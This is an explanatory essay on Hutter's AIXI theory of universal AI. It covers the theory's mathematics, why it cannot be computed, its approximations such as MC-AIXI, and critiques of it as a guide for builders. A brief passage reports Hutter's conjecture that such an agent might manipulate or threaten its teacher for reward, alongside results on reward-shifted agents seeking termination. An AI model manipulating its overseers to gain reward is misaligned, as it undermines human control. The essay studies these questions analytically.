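# Marcus Hutter's case that AIXI should guide the building of general AI

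## What is AIXI, and why can it not be run?

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate, starting with no knowledge of that environment. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. It is part of the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. The theory of AIXI and its variants is called Universal AI. AIXI provably cannot be run, but Hutter still holds that it defines general intelligence and that people who build AI should use it as a guide.

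In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed a formal solution to the problem of what an agent should do when its designers know in advance neither the goal it will have to pursue nor the environment it will meet. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls the solution AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for its probability distribution. A second paper from that year, *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability*, uses the spelling AIXI. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) motivates the project with a thought experiment about unlimited computing power. Such power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search every line of play, but it would not produce a car driver. Nobody has yet written down in mathematical terms what problem a driver is solving, and Hutter offers AIXI as the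 missing definition.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. At step k the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. This repeats until step m, the agent's horizon. The environment is whatever receives the actions and returns the percepts, including any people. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions and percepts.

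Only the reward defines the agent's goals. In chess, the environment might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The agent has to maximise the sum of its future rewards, because a player that considered only the next reward would rarely have a reason to prefer one move to another. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) has the environment alone set the reward because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and want to dictate what counts as good.

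This setting is more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Most methods in this field assume that the present state, such as a board position, contains everything relevant, and that similar states recur, so the system can learn from repetition. Hutter treats the entire history as the state, so no state occurs twice and the agent needs another basis for applying what it has learned to new states.

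### Predicting: Solomonoff induction

That ground is simplicity, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

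In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. He imagined feeding a universal machine U with random coin tosses in place of a program, and asked how likely its output was to begin with a given string x. The answer is the universal prior:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and an eleven-bit program contributes half as much. Solomonoff induction updates this prior on the data seen so far. It drops the programs whose output disagrees with the data and predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence to Epicurus, and the preference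 for the simplest one to Ockham.

The method provably works on a wide class of data. If a program generates the sequence, the predictor's error at each step can be measured as the gap between 1 and the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over an infinite run, total at most ½ ln 2 times the complexity of the sequence. For a sequence that a 1,000-bit program can generate, the total never exceeds about 347, so the errors must shrink towards zero. A similar bound holds where chance plays a part, provided that a computer could calculate the probabilities.

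### Acting: the AIXI formula

A predictor only watches. An agent also changes what it will see next, so Hutter joined Solomonoff's prior to the standard theory of planning under uncertainty. If the agent knew the true probabilities of its environment, it could draw a tree of everything that might follow: its possible actions, the possible percepts after each, its possible actions after those, and so on to the horizon. Working back from the tips, it would average over percepts, which it does not control, and take the maximum over actions, which it does. AIXI makes the same calculation with the universal prior in place of the true probabilities. At step k it takes the action

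$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\ldots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment. When the universal machine U runs q with the actions a₁ to aₘ, it returns the observations o and rewards r. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole sequence of percepts, including those the agent has already received. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that fail to reproduce its past percepts. Each remaining program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the horizon m. The alternating sums and maxima form the planning tree, with a sum over every possible percept and a maximum over every possible action. The "arg max" selects the present action,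 which is the first step of the best plan.

The order of the sums and maxima matters. Each maximum is to the right of the earlier sums, so the agent chooses a branching plan, in which a later action may depend on what it has seen by then.

### Two levers

Suppose the agent faces two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.5. Suppose also that only two programs fit the history, though the real AIXI would weigh infinitely many. The first program is 3 bits long, and in it the right lever always gives 0. The second is 5 bits long, and in it the right lever always gives 1. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, or 4/5 and 1/5 once scaled to sum to one.

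Always pulling left earns 0.5m over m steps. Alternatively the agent can try the right lever once and then act on the result. With probability 4/5 it gets nothing and goes back to the left lever for the other m − 1 steps. With probability 1/5 it gets 1 and stays on the right for good. The expected total is

$$\tfrac45\cdot 0.5\,(m-1)+\tfrac15\cdot m = 0.6m-0.4.$$

This exceeds 0.5m only when m is greater than 4. With three steps left, trying the right lever is worth 1.4 and staying with the left is worth 1.5, so AIXI pulls left. With five steps left, trying the right lever is worth 2.6 and staying with the left is worth 2.5, so AIXI explores. With a hundred, the values are 59.6 and 50. An agent that had to fix its whole sequence of pulls in advance would never try the right lever, because it couldn't react to the result and each pull there would be worth only 0.2 on average.

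So AIXI needs no added rule for exploration. It tries something unfamiliar when the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it. Hutter compares this to the classical Bayesian treatment of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. Many practical learning systems do have an added rule, usually to act at random a small fraction of the time. Even recent work in Universal AI can need one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent that estimates the long-run reward of each action directly, without modelling the environment, and gives it a fixed rate of random exploration.

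But the value of that information depends on the prior. In this example, the odds against the generous program are 4 to 1, so AIXI explores only if more than 4 steps remain. If that program were 7 bits long, the odds would be 16 to 1 and AIXI would need more than 16 steps, with each further bit doubling that number.

### Why no computer can run it

AIXI's sum covers infinitely many programs. A computer can start computing this sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that reproduces the history. The total can only rise, but nobody can know how much weight is still missing, because some programs compute forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that will eventually produce it.

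Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions, even by a shortcut that avoids the sum, whichever universal machine AIXI is built on. They suppose that such a program exists and derive a contradiction. Someone could then write an environment that contains the program. This environment gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the agent's first deviation onwards. Because this environment is itself a program, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior.

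In that environment, AIXI earns 0 at every step. Since it learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, the reward it expects (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls towards 0 and eventually below w. Yet the hostile environment has predicted every percept correctly, so it still has a weight of at least w, and deviating there would earn the full reward from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, which is more than the action AIXI takes. But AIXI by definition takes the action worth most, so the supposition must be false.

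Incomputability comes in degrees, and the degree matters to Hutter's case. Some quantities that no program can calculate outright are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though it never indicates that the answer is final. Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, since it would otherwise be "useless to guide practical research". *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter found that by default they are not.

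One obstacle is ties. In the lever example with exactly four steps left, both plans are worth 2.0. A program that could only approximate the two values ever more closely might keep switching which plan it ranks higher and never establish that they are equal. The other obstacle arises when the horizon is infinite. Hutter's original definition then counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, and some of the programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. Both obstacles can be removed by counting all rewards received and accepting an agent whose expected reward is within some small margin of the best. Unlike exact AIXI, this near-optimal version is limit-computable, but the result has little practical value because, as Hutter concedes, the convergence is extremely slow.

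### AIXItl, the version that could run in principle

Hutter's answer was a second agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per step. The idea, already present in the first paper of 2000, resembles the monkeys at typewriters who eventually produce Shakespeare. If some program within those limits behaves intelligently, a machine that runs every program within them will run that one too, but the hard part is identifying it.

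The natural way to judge each program is by the reward that AIXI's own prior would lead one to expect from it, but nobody can compute that figure. Hutter therefore requires each program to output an action and an estimate of its own expected reward at every step, and he admits only programs that provably never overestimate that reward.

1. Write out every string of bits up to a chosen proof length. Check which of them are valid proofs, in a fixed system of logic, that some program never overstates its expected reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
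2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. Give the history so far to each remaining program and run it for time t. A program that misses the deadline gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and go back to the third step.

The proofs prevent a bad program from winning with an inflated estimate. In the lever example with ten steps left, pulling left throughout is worth 5.0, and trying the right lever first is worth 5.6. A program that recommends the right lever with an estimate of 9 would fail the test. With an estimate of 5.5, it could pass, and would beat a rival that recommends the left lever with an estimate of 5.0. But if no estimate above 4.9 could be proved valid for the better program, AIXItl would follow the rival and pull left.

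The algorithm is short but takes an enormous amount of time to run. Each step takes time of order t · 2^l, because the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit of length. At l = 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs. A computer that got through a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Before the first action, the algorithm must search for proofs. The time this takes also grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, which are typically much longer than the programs. Hutter acknowledges that this setup takes far longer than the rest of the computation over any reasonable number of steps.

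The theorem about AIXItl is narrower than Hutter's summaries suggest. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, he calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the bounds t and l. The theorem covers an agent only if it meets three conditions: its program is at most l bits long, it needs at most time t per step, and there is a proof within the chosen proof length that it never overstates its expected reward. At every step and after every history, AIXItl's estimate of its expected reward is at least as high as that of any such agent, but the theorem does not compare the rewards they go on to earn.

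Hutter acknowledged several gaps in the theorem. Even if a program never overestimates its reward, there may be no proof of this, or only a very long one. AIXItl may also switch programs from one step to the next, and the new program may handle badly a position that the previous one set up, much as a chess player struggles to finish someone else's game. Most important, a program may act well but be unable to show this in reasonable time. Hutter doubted that good decisions beyond a certain level of complexity are ever made entirely without some process of justifying them, but he allowed that this justification might not translate into a usable estimate of reward. The theorem doesn't cover a neural network that plays superb chess if nobody can supply the required proof, however small and fast the network is.

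## Why does Hutter think the theory should guide builders, and do its guarantees hold?

### What Hutter claims

Nobody can run AIXI, so it has to be useful to builders in some other way. Hutter has long said that AIXI is the limit that real systems approach as they improve. He has also long made the stronger claim that the theory should guide the work, by setting the target and suggesting what to approximate. It is much harder to find him making the boldest claim, that nobody can build AGI until the theory is in place.

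Hutter was cautious in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence: A Mathematical Top-Down Approach* (2007). He offered AIXI as "a suggestion" for a definition of AI and said it "may overcome all (except computational) problems" of earlier reinforcement learning.

Hutter is more forceful in his 2012 review, where he writes that the lack of agreement on what intelligence is "has held up progress". This is the closest he comes to putting theory first. But he also describes two routes to intelligent machines. Most researchers work bottom-up, improving algorithms and widening their use, while a top-down approach starts from a general principle and derives approximations. Hutter suggests that truly intelligent machines may arrive when the two "meet in the middle", so he doesn't expect bottom-up researchers to wait for the theory. He does expect it to speed up their work, and he calls AIXI a gold standard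 that practical general-purpose programs "should aim for".

By 2020 Hutter had softened his advice. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, he again called AIXI a gold standard and said "this is the limit". He said it could inspire bottom-up researchers when choosing a direction, but he also called it "completely useless from a practical point of view". Asked what it would take to build AGI, he favoured training an agent in a virtual environment, possibly a simulated 3D world, and did not say that anyone should finish the theory first.

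The later statements repeat the claim about the limit. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". In November 2025 Hutter spoke at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide. The abstract for the talk (AIML, 2025) repeats the 2007 claim but omits the "may", saying that the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions".

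Even if that is true, it may not help a builder much. Hutter's own comparison is chess, where the minimax rule (assume that the opponent always makes the best reply) has long defined perfect play. Programmers therefore knew what to approximate, but nearly all the work of writing a strong chess program was in figuring out how to compute a good approximation.

### What the theory would give a builder

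Hutter's argument that AIXI should guide builders starts from the value of a mathematical definition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he defends the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, against some of its critics. But he complains that it gives no guidance on how to develop a system that would pass. Builders can only make something, run the test and try again. A mathematical definition can be analysed before anything is built. He points to physics, where people confused speed with acceleration until somebody defined both, and energy was mysterious until it had a formula.

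Hutter suggests that a researcher who is unsure how to evaluate a system, or how to stop it from overfitting its data, can look at how AIXI handles the problem and then replace the parts that are impractical to run with approximations. An ordinary file compressor can stand in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a search that samples possible futures for the full planning tree.

Fridman raised the objection that intelligence is inseparable from limited resources, so a definition that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out the essential part. Hutter answered that a definition including those limits would be even more useful, but that nobody had produced a halfway satisfactory one. He added that scientists in other fields settle what is true before they ask how long it takes to compute. This is a fair defence of AIXI as a definition but a weaker one of AIXI as a guide, since most of a builder's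 choices are about what to give up when computing power runs short.

The definition also yields a measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argue that without a more precise definition of intelligence the field will lack reliable ways to measure its progress. The measure they have in mind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the score of a policy π is

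$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V is the policy's expected total reward there. A perfect result in an environment with a complexity of 30 bits therefore adds at most about a billionth to the score.

This gives specialists a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the simple ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence for AIXI, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed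 to match AIXI's equations. Any reason to doubt that AIXI is the ideal agent is also a reason to doubt the score.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, since K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they prefer a clean definition with imperfect tests. They compare their score to the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, and if mathematicians defined randomness by such a set, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every test.

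The third benefit is knowing an agent's motives before anyone builds it. In 2012 Hutter listed some guesses, including that AIXI would probably improve itself, since that helps it collect reward, and that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more. He presented most of these guesses as open questions that the theory would let people settle by proof.

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter settled one of them in 2016. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that an environment that stops producing percepts can represent the agent's death, after which it receives no more reward. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that an agent with ten steps left expects 0.7 at each. Living on is worth 7 and dying at once is worth 0, so it stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living on is worth −3 and dying is still worth 0,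 so the agent takes any certain way to end its life. The change looks harmless because it does not affect the ranking of two plans that last equally long. A designer can work out this danger on paper. The result applies to a real system only to the extent that the system maximises its expected total reward, which a trained neural network need not do.

### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

All this matters more if AIXI is the best possible agent. The 2012 review lists several results in its favour: AIXI learns to predict correctly, it has the highest Legg-Hutter score, and no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that these results establish far less than they seem to.

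Their main construction begins with any computable policy, however poor. They imagine an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows this policy, but turns into "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, the first time the agent deviates. Their prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of only ε/2, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the policy, the two produce identical percepts, so no evidence can shift the odds between them.

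If ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of hell. With values between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.01. Suppose the task is to guess a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI still follows it and averages a reward of 1/3 per guess, although tossing a coin would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

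A prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine. This choice is usually said to matter little because changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. In this example the constant is only seven bits in one direction, because the rigged machine can run any program written for the ordinary one with seven bits added. For a predictor, those bits raise the bound on total squared error by about 2.4, but it soon recovers because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes, so AIXI learns the true value of its own behaviour but may never learn the value of what it doesn't try.

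Other priors cause different failures. For any fixed lifetime, there is a machine on which AIXI assigns every action the same value, though only because the machine has no programs shorter than that lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter also showed that one of AIXI's best-known guarantees, Pareto optimality, is trivial because every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this definition. But for any two policies that sometimes act differently, there is a computable environment in which both reach a point where their actions differ, and from then on the first gets a reward of 1 forever and the second gets 0. The second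 therefore can't do at least as well as the first in every environment. This argument works for any choice of first policy, so even a policy that does nothing is Pareto optimal.

The Legg-Hutter score has a similar problem, because its weights depend on the same choice of machine. Consider an environment in which the agent's first action determines all later rewards. The action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and some very stupid agents score at least 0.999. Any computable policy can come as close as one likes to the top score, given a suitable choice of machine.

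Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which they agree are unnatural. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but then the reference machine would have to be natural too. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard.

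Hutter's public descriptions of AIXI have changed less than this verdict suggests. In 2020 he told Fridman that he had proved AIXI to be the most intelligent agent anybody could build, given infinite computing power, and that it had no parameters to control. The AIML abstract of 2025 still calls the theory "parameter-free". Strictly, the universal machine is a parameter, and the 2015 theorems show that the choice of machine can determine everything the agent does. This is a serious gap for a builder, because the theory recommends preferring simple explanations but does not determine which explanations count as simple.

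### Exploring more, and what it costs

One reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as though that environment were the true one. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. In the earlier two-lever example, it would at first pick the generous program one time in five and so pull the right lever, however few steps remained. Under the dogmatic prior, it would depart from the poor policy about one time in a hundred. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that adding such exploration to AIXI can make its policy asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment it considers possible, its behaviour approaches the best still achievable from its current situation.

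The final words of that guarantee greatly weaken it. If hell is real and the agent enters it while exploring, every action has value 0 from then on, so the agent is acting optimally whatever it does. Leike and Hutter raise the same problem for BayesExp, an agent that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI and whose average shortfall from the best available reward shrinks to zero. BayesExp can meet this standard by walking into a trap, and to guarantee that it meets the standard, it must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

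A stronger guarantee holds for plain Bayesian agents like AIXI in a narrower class of environments, where the present state contains everything relevant and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Hutter denies that the real world is like this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he gives the example of a driver who ruins the rest of his life through one second of inattention. Builders therefore can't rely on this guarantee in the real world, where the agent must risk either never finding the best policy or never recovering from a mistake made while searching for it.

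### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also not part of the world it models, so nothing in that world can alter its computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. A real AI runs on hardware that other things in the world can damage, copy or reprogram. Nate Soares, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a theory of intelligence has to deal with this.

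The difficulty is partly mathematical. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI or a second agent like it. Adding the second agent to the hypotheses does not help, because the first agent's best policy may then change, the second agent then needs a new hypothesis about the first, and so on without end.

Researchers at the same institute got around this problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will output, even when the program can consult the same oracle. If a program asks the oracle whether its own output will be 0 or 1 and then does the opposite, any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random, with equal odds, so the program outputs 0 half the time, which matches the oracle's odds. An AIXI built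 on such a device can include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underappreciated. One of these oracles is limit-computable, which gives the resulting agent a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. But the approach still assumes unbounded computation, a serious limitation that leaves it unclear how the agent would treat its own self-improvement.

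Wyeth and Hutter also tested the simplest repair, letting AIXI predict its own actions with the same universal prior it uses for percepts. In an environment where the reward just copies the last action, this agent's predictions never become reliable after some sequences of actions. Wyeth and Hutter chose those actions to be as unhelpful as possible, and they do not know whether the agent would ever produce them itself. A rescaled version of the prior does learn every deterministic environment.

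Meulemans and colleagues go furthest. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so its decisions are evidence about the universe it lives in. They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI. Each copy gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The embedded agent predicts that its copy will decide as it does, so it can cooperate.

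The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, since one piece of code can describe both.

This answers much of the objection in theory, but the new agents are still incomputable, and they must all share an oracle that in effect fixes a consistent set of answers for them in advance. Any version that runs on a real computer will probably have to leave the true universe out of its hypotheses. The paper also leaves open how such an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure, which is among the questions builders would most like answered.

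The repair makes the problem of dogmatic priors worse. A false belief about the outside world can trap the original AIXI. An embedded agent can also believe that deviating from a policy is itself strong evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response.

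### Are all computable worlds the right target?

Another objection is that an agent that does best on average across all computable environments may be the wrong ideal, because most of those environments look nothing like the tasks people want done. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a stated range of tasks, and he took the human range as the one that matters.

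Legg and Hutter had already defended using a broad set of environments in 2007. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter consider this flexibility the point of intelligence. They argue that any narrower set would depend on someone's choice of which environments count. They did not include every mathematically possible environment, because most of those have no finite description and little structure to learn. They also argue that there is no evidence that the physical universe is not computable.

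*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a measure of decision-making across many environments but objects to the weights, because it "cannot sympathize" with the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter defend the razor by arguing that people already treat it as part of intelligence. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets the mark in an intelligence test, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter offered two justifications. One can accept the razor because science has succeeded with it, or one can assume that the world is simple and then prove that the razor is, in a certain sense, the best one can do. Neither shows that the world is simple as measured by any particular universal machine, which is what the weights require.

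Breadth has another drawback, which Legg and Hutter noticed themselves. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If not, a system could match a human's score without being able to do a human's work, and the score would be a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

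## Has the theory helped to produce working AI?

### A program built from AIXI

Nine years after Hutter defined AIXI, it was still unclear whether anyone could build something practical from it. AIXItl, a computable version, is far too slow to use. Then *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), which Hutter co-authored, described MC-AIXI, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. MC-AIXI keeps AIXI's learning and planning but handles each with a method that needs less computation.

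AIXI learns by weighing every program that could be its environment. MC-AIXI writes its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits, and weighs only rules that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. It estimates the probabilities in these rules by counting. For example, if the bits 1, 0 have been followed by a 1 three times and by a 0 once, it estimates the probability of a 1 following them next time as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1), or 0.7.

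Each rule is a tree that branches on the last bit, then perhaps on the one before it, and so on up to a fixed depth. Each extra bit in a tree's description halves its weight, as each extra bit of program length does in the universal prior. With a maximum depth of three, a tree that ignores the past takes one bit to describe and has a weight of 1/2, while a tree that branches twice takes five bits and has a weight of 1/32. There are 458,330 possible trees of depth five or less, and MC-AIXI used depths of 32 to 96. But context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, computes the exact weighted prediction of all the trees. It stores a single large tree in which each node holds an even blend of two predictions, one from stopping there and one from looking one bit further back. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, which number fewer than a hundred even at depth 96.

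Exact planning would have to consider every action and every percept at each step. Veness and colleagues' version of noughts and crosses has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so planning nine steps ahead would involve about 10⁴⁷ branches. MC-AIXI instead samples possible futures, using Monte Carlo tree search. In each sample it picks actions that did well in earlier samples, with a bonus for rarely tried ones, and draws the percepts at random from its learned model. When it reaches a situation no earlier sample reached, it plays random actions up to the horizon. It then updates the average reward at every point it passed through. After 500 samples, or up to 25,000 in the harder games, it takes the action with the best average. With unlimited samples, these averages would converge to the values that exact planning gives.

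Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine games without giving it the rules. The games were two mazes, a 4×4 grid, two versions of a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), and a version of Pac-Man. After five million rounds of practice at Kuhn poker, the agent won an average of 0.06 chips a round from a game-theoretically optimal opponent. The most anyone can average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. At noughts and crosses, with 2 points for a win, it averaged 0.60 points a move against an opponent that moved at random. Winning every game in three moves would give 0.67. The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners wherever the three competed.

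Pac-Man was the hardest test. The agent did not know the layout of the maze and received only 16 bits of information at each step, such as whether there was a wall beside it or a ghost in its line of sight. Its average reward rose with practice and with more search, but nobody knows the best possible score, and neither rival was tested on the game. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets Pac-Man eat them. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

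The method did not scale, mainly because its trees keep a separate counter for each pattern of recent bits. What the agent learns about one pattern therefore helps it little with a similar one. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has more bits than the deepest tree could cover, and changing one pixel can create a pattern the agent has never seen. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

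The approximation also lost one of AIXI's most attractive features, the ability to work out when exploration is worthwhile. That requires planning much further ahead than MC-AIXI could, so the programmers made it act at random part of the time. In noughts and crosses, it was still choosing about 60% of its practice moves at random after half a million moves.

### The route to DeepMind

Hutter's ideas reached industry mainly through researchers who moved there. Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter in Switzerland in 2008, and co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hutter joined it as a senior researcher in 2019. Veness and David Silver, who both co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper, also went there. More recently, Elliot Catt wrote his thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*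 (2022), under Hutter and Veness, and was publishing from Google DeepMind a year later.

So several people at a leading AI company knew AIXI well and could have built on it. Judging by the systems that made DeepMind famous, they mostly did something else. Veness, Silver and Legg all co-wrote the paper on DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, compares DQN with AIXI and its relatives. Unlike AIXI, DQN has no model of its environment, doesn't plan, and is not Bayes-optimal, meaning that it does not make the best decisions given a weighted set of hypotheses.

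Silver also led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of Monte Carlo tree search. Programmers were already using this method in Go before 2009, and Veness and colleagues borrowed it from them for MC-AIXI, so its use in AlphaGo doesn't show a debt to MC-AIXI.

### The engineers' objection

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of the task. He singled out two such general methods, search and learning.

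Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to show that working AI can be built without Hutter's theory. Their builders took the transformer, a type of neural network designed for translation, and trained it to predict the next word or piece of a word in ever more text. They did not need AIXI or a definition of general intelligence to do this.

Sutton's essay counts against AIXI less than this suggests, because AIXI contains no knowledge of any particular task, only a learning rule and a search. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) qualify Sutton's lesson in *From AGI to ASI*. They argue that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every problem harder than a toy, including chess, and that the gains have come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to judge a position without playing it out. This counts against AIXI as a guide,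 because AIXI searches everything and offers no such shortcuts.

### Are language models approximating Solomonoff induction?

Defenders of Universal AI can reply that the engineers were approximating it without meaning to. The argument begins with log loss, the quantity that training reduces. If a model gave a probability of 1/8 to the word that came next, its loss on that word is 3 bits, since 1/8 is 2⁻³. With a probability of 1/2, the loss would be 1 bit.

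Suppose that half of the training sequences consist entirely of ones and the other half are fair coin tosses. After three ones in a row, the first source is eight times as likely as the second. The best estimate of the chance of another one is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 17/18. A network that minimises the log loss has to give this answer, even though nobody programmed it to weigh hypotheses. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result:

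$$\text{average loss of } \rho \;=\; H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

Here ρ is the trained predictor and ξ is the mixture of all the sources, each weighted by how often it occurs in training. The first term is the randomness in the data, which no predictor can remove. The second is the gap between the predictor and the mixture, which is zero only when they agree. So if the sources occurred in the proportions of the universal prior, perfect training would produce Solomonoff induction.

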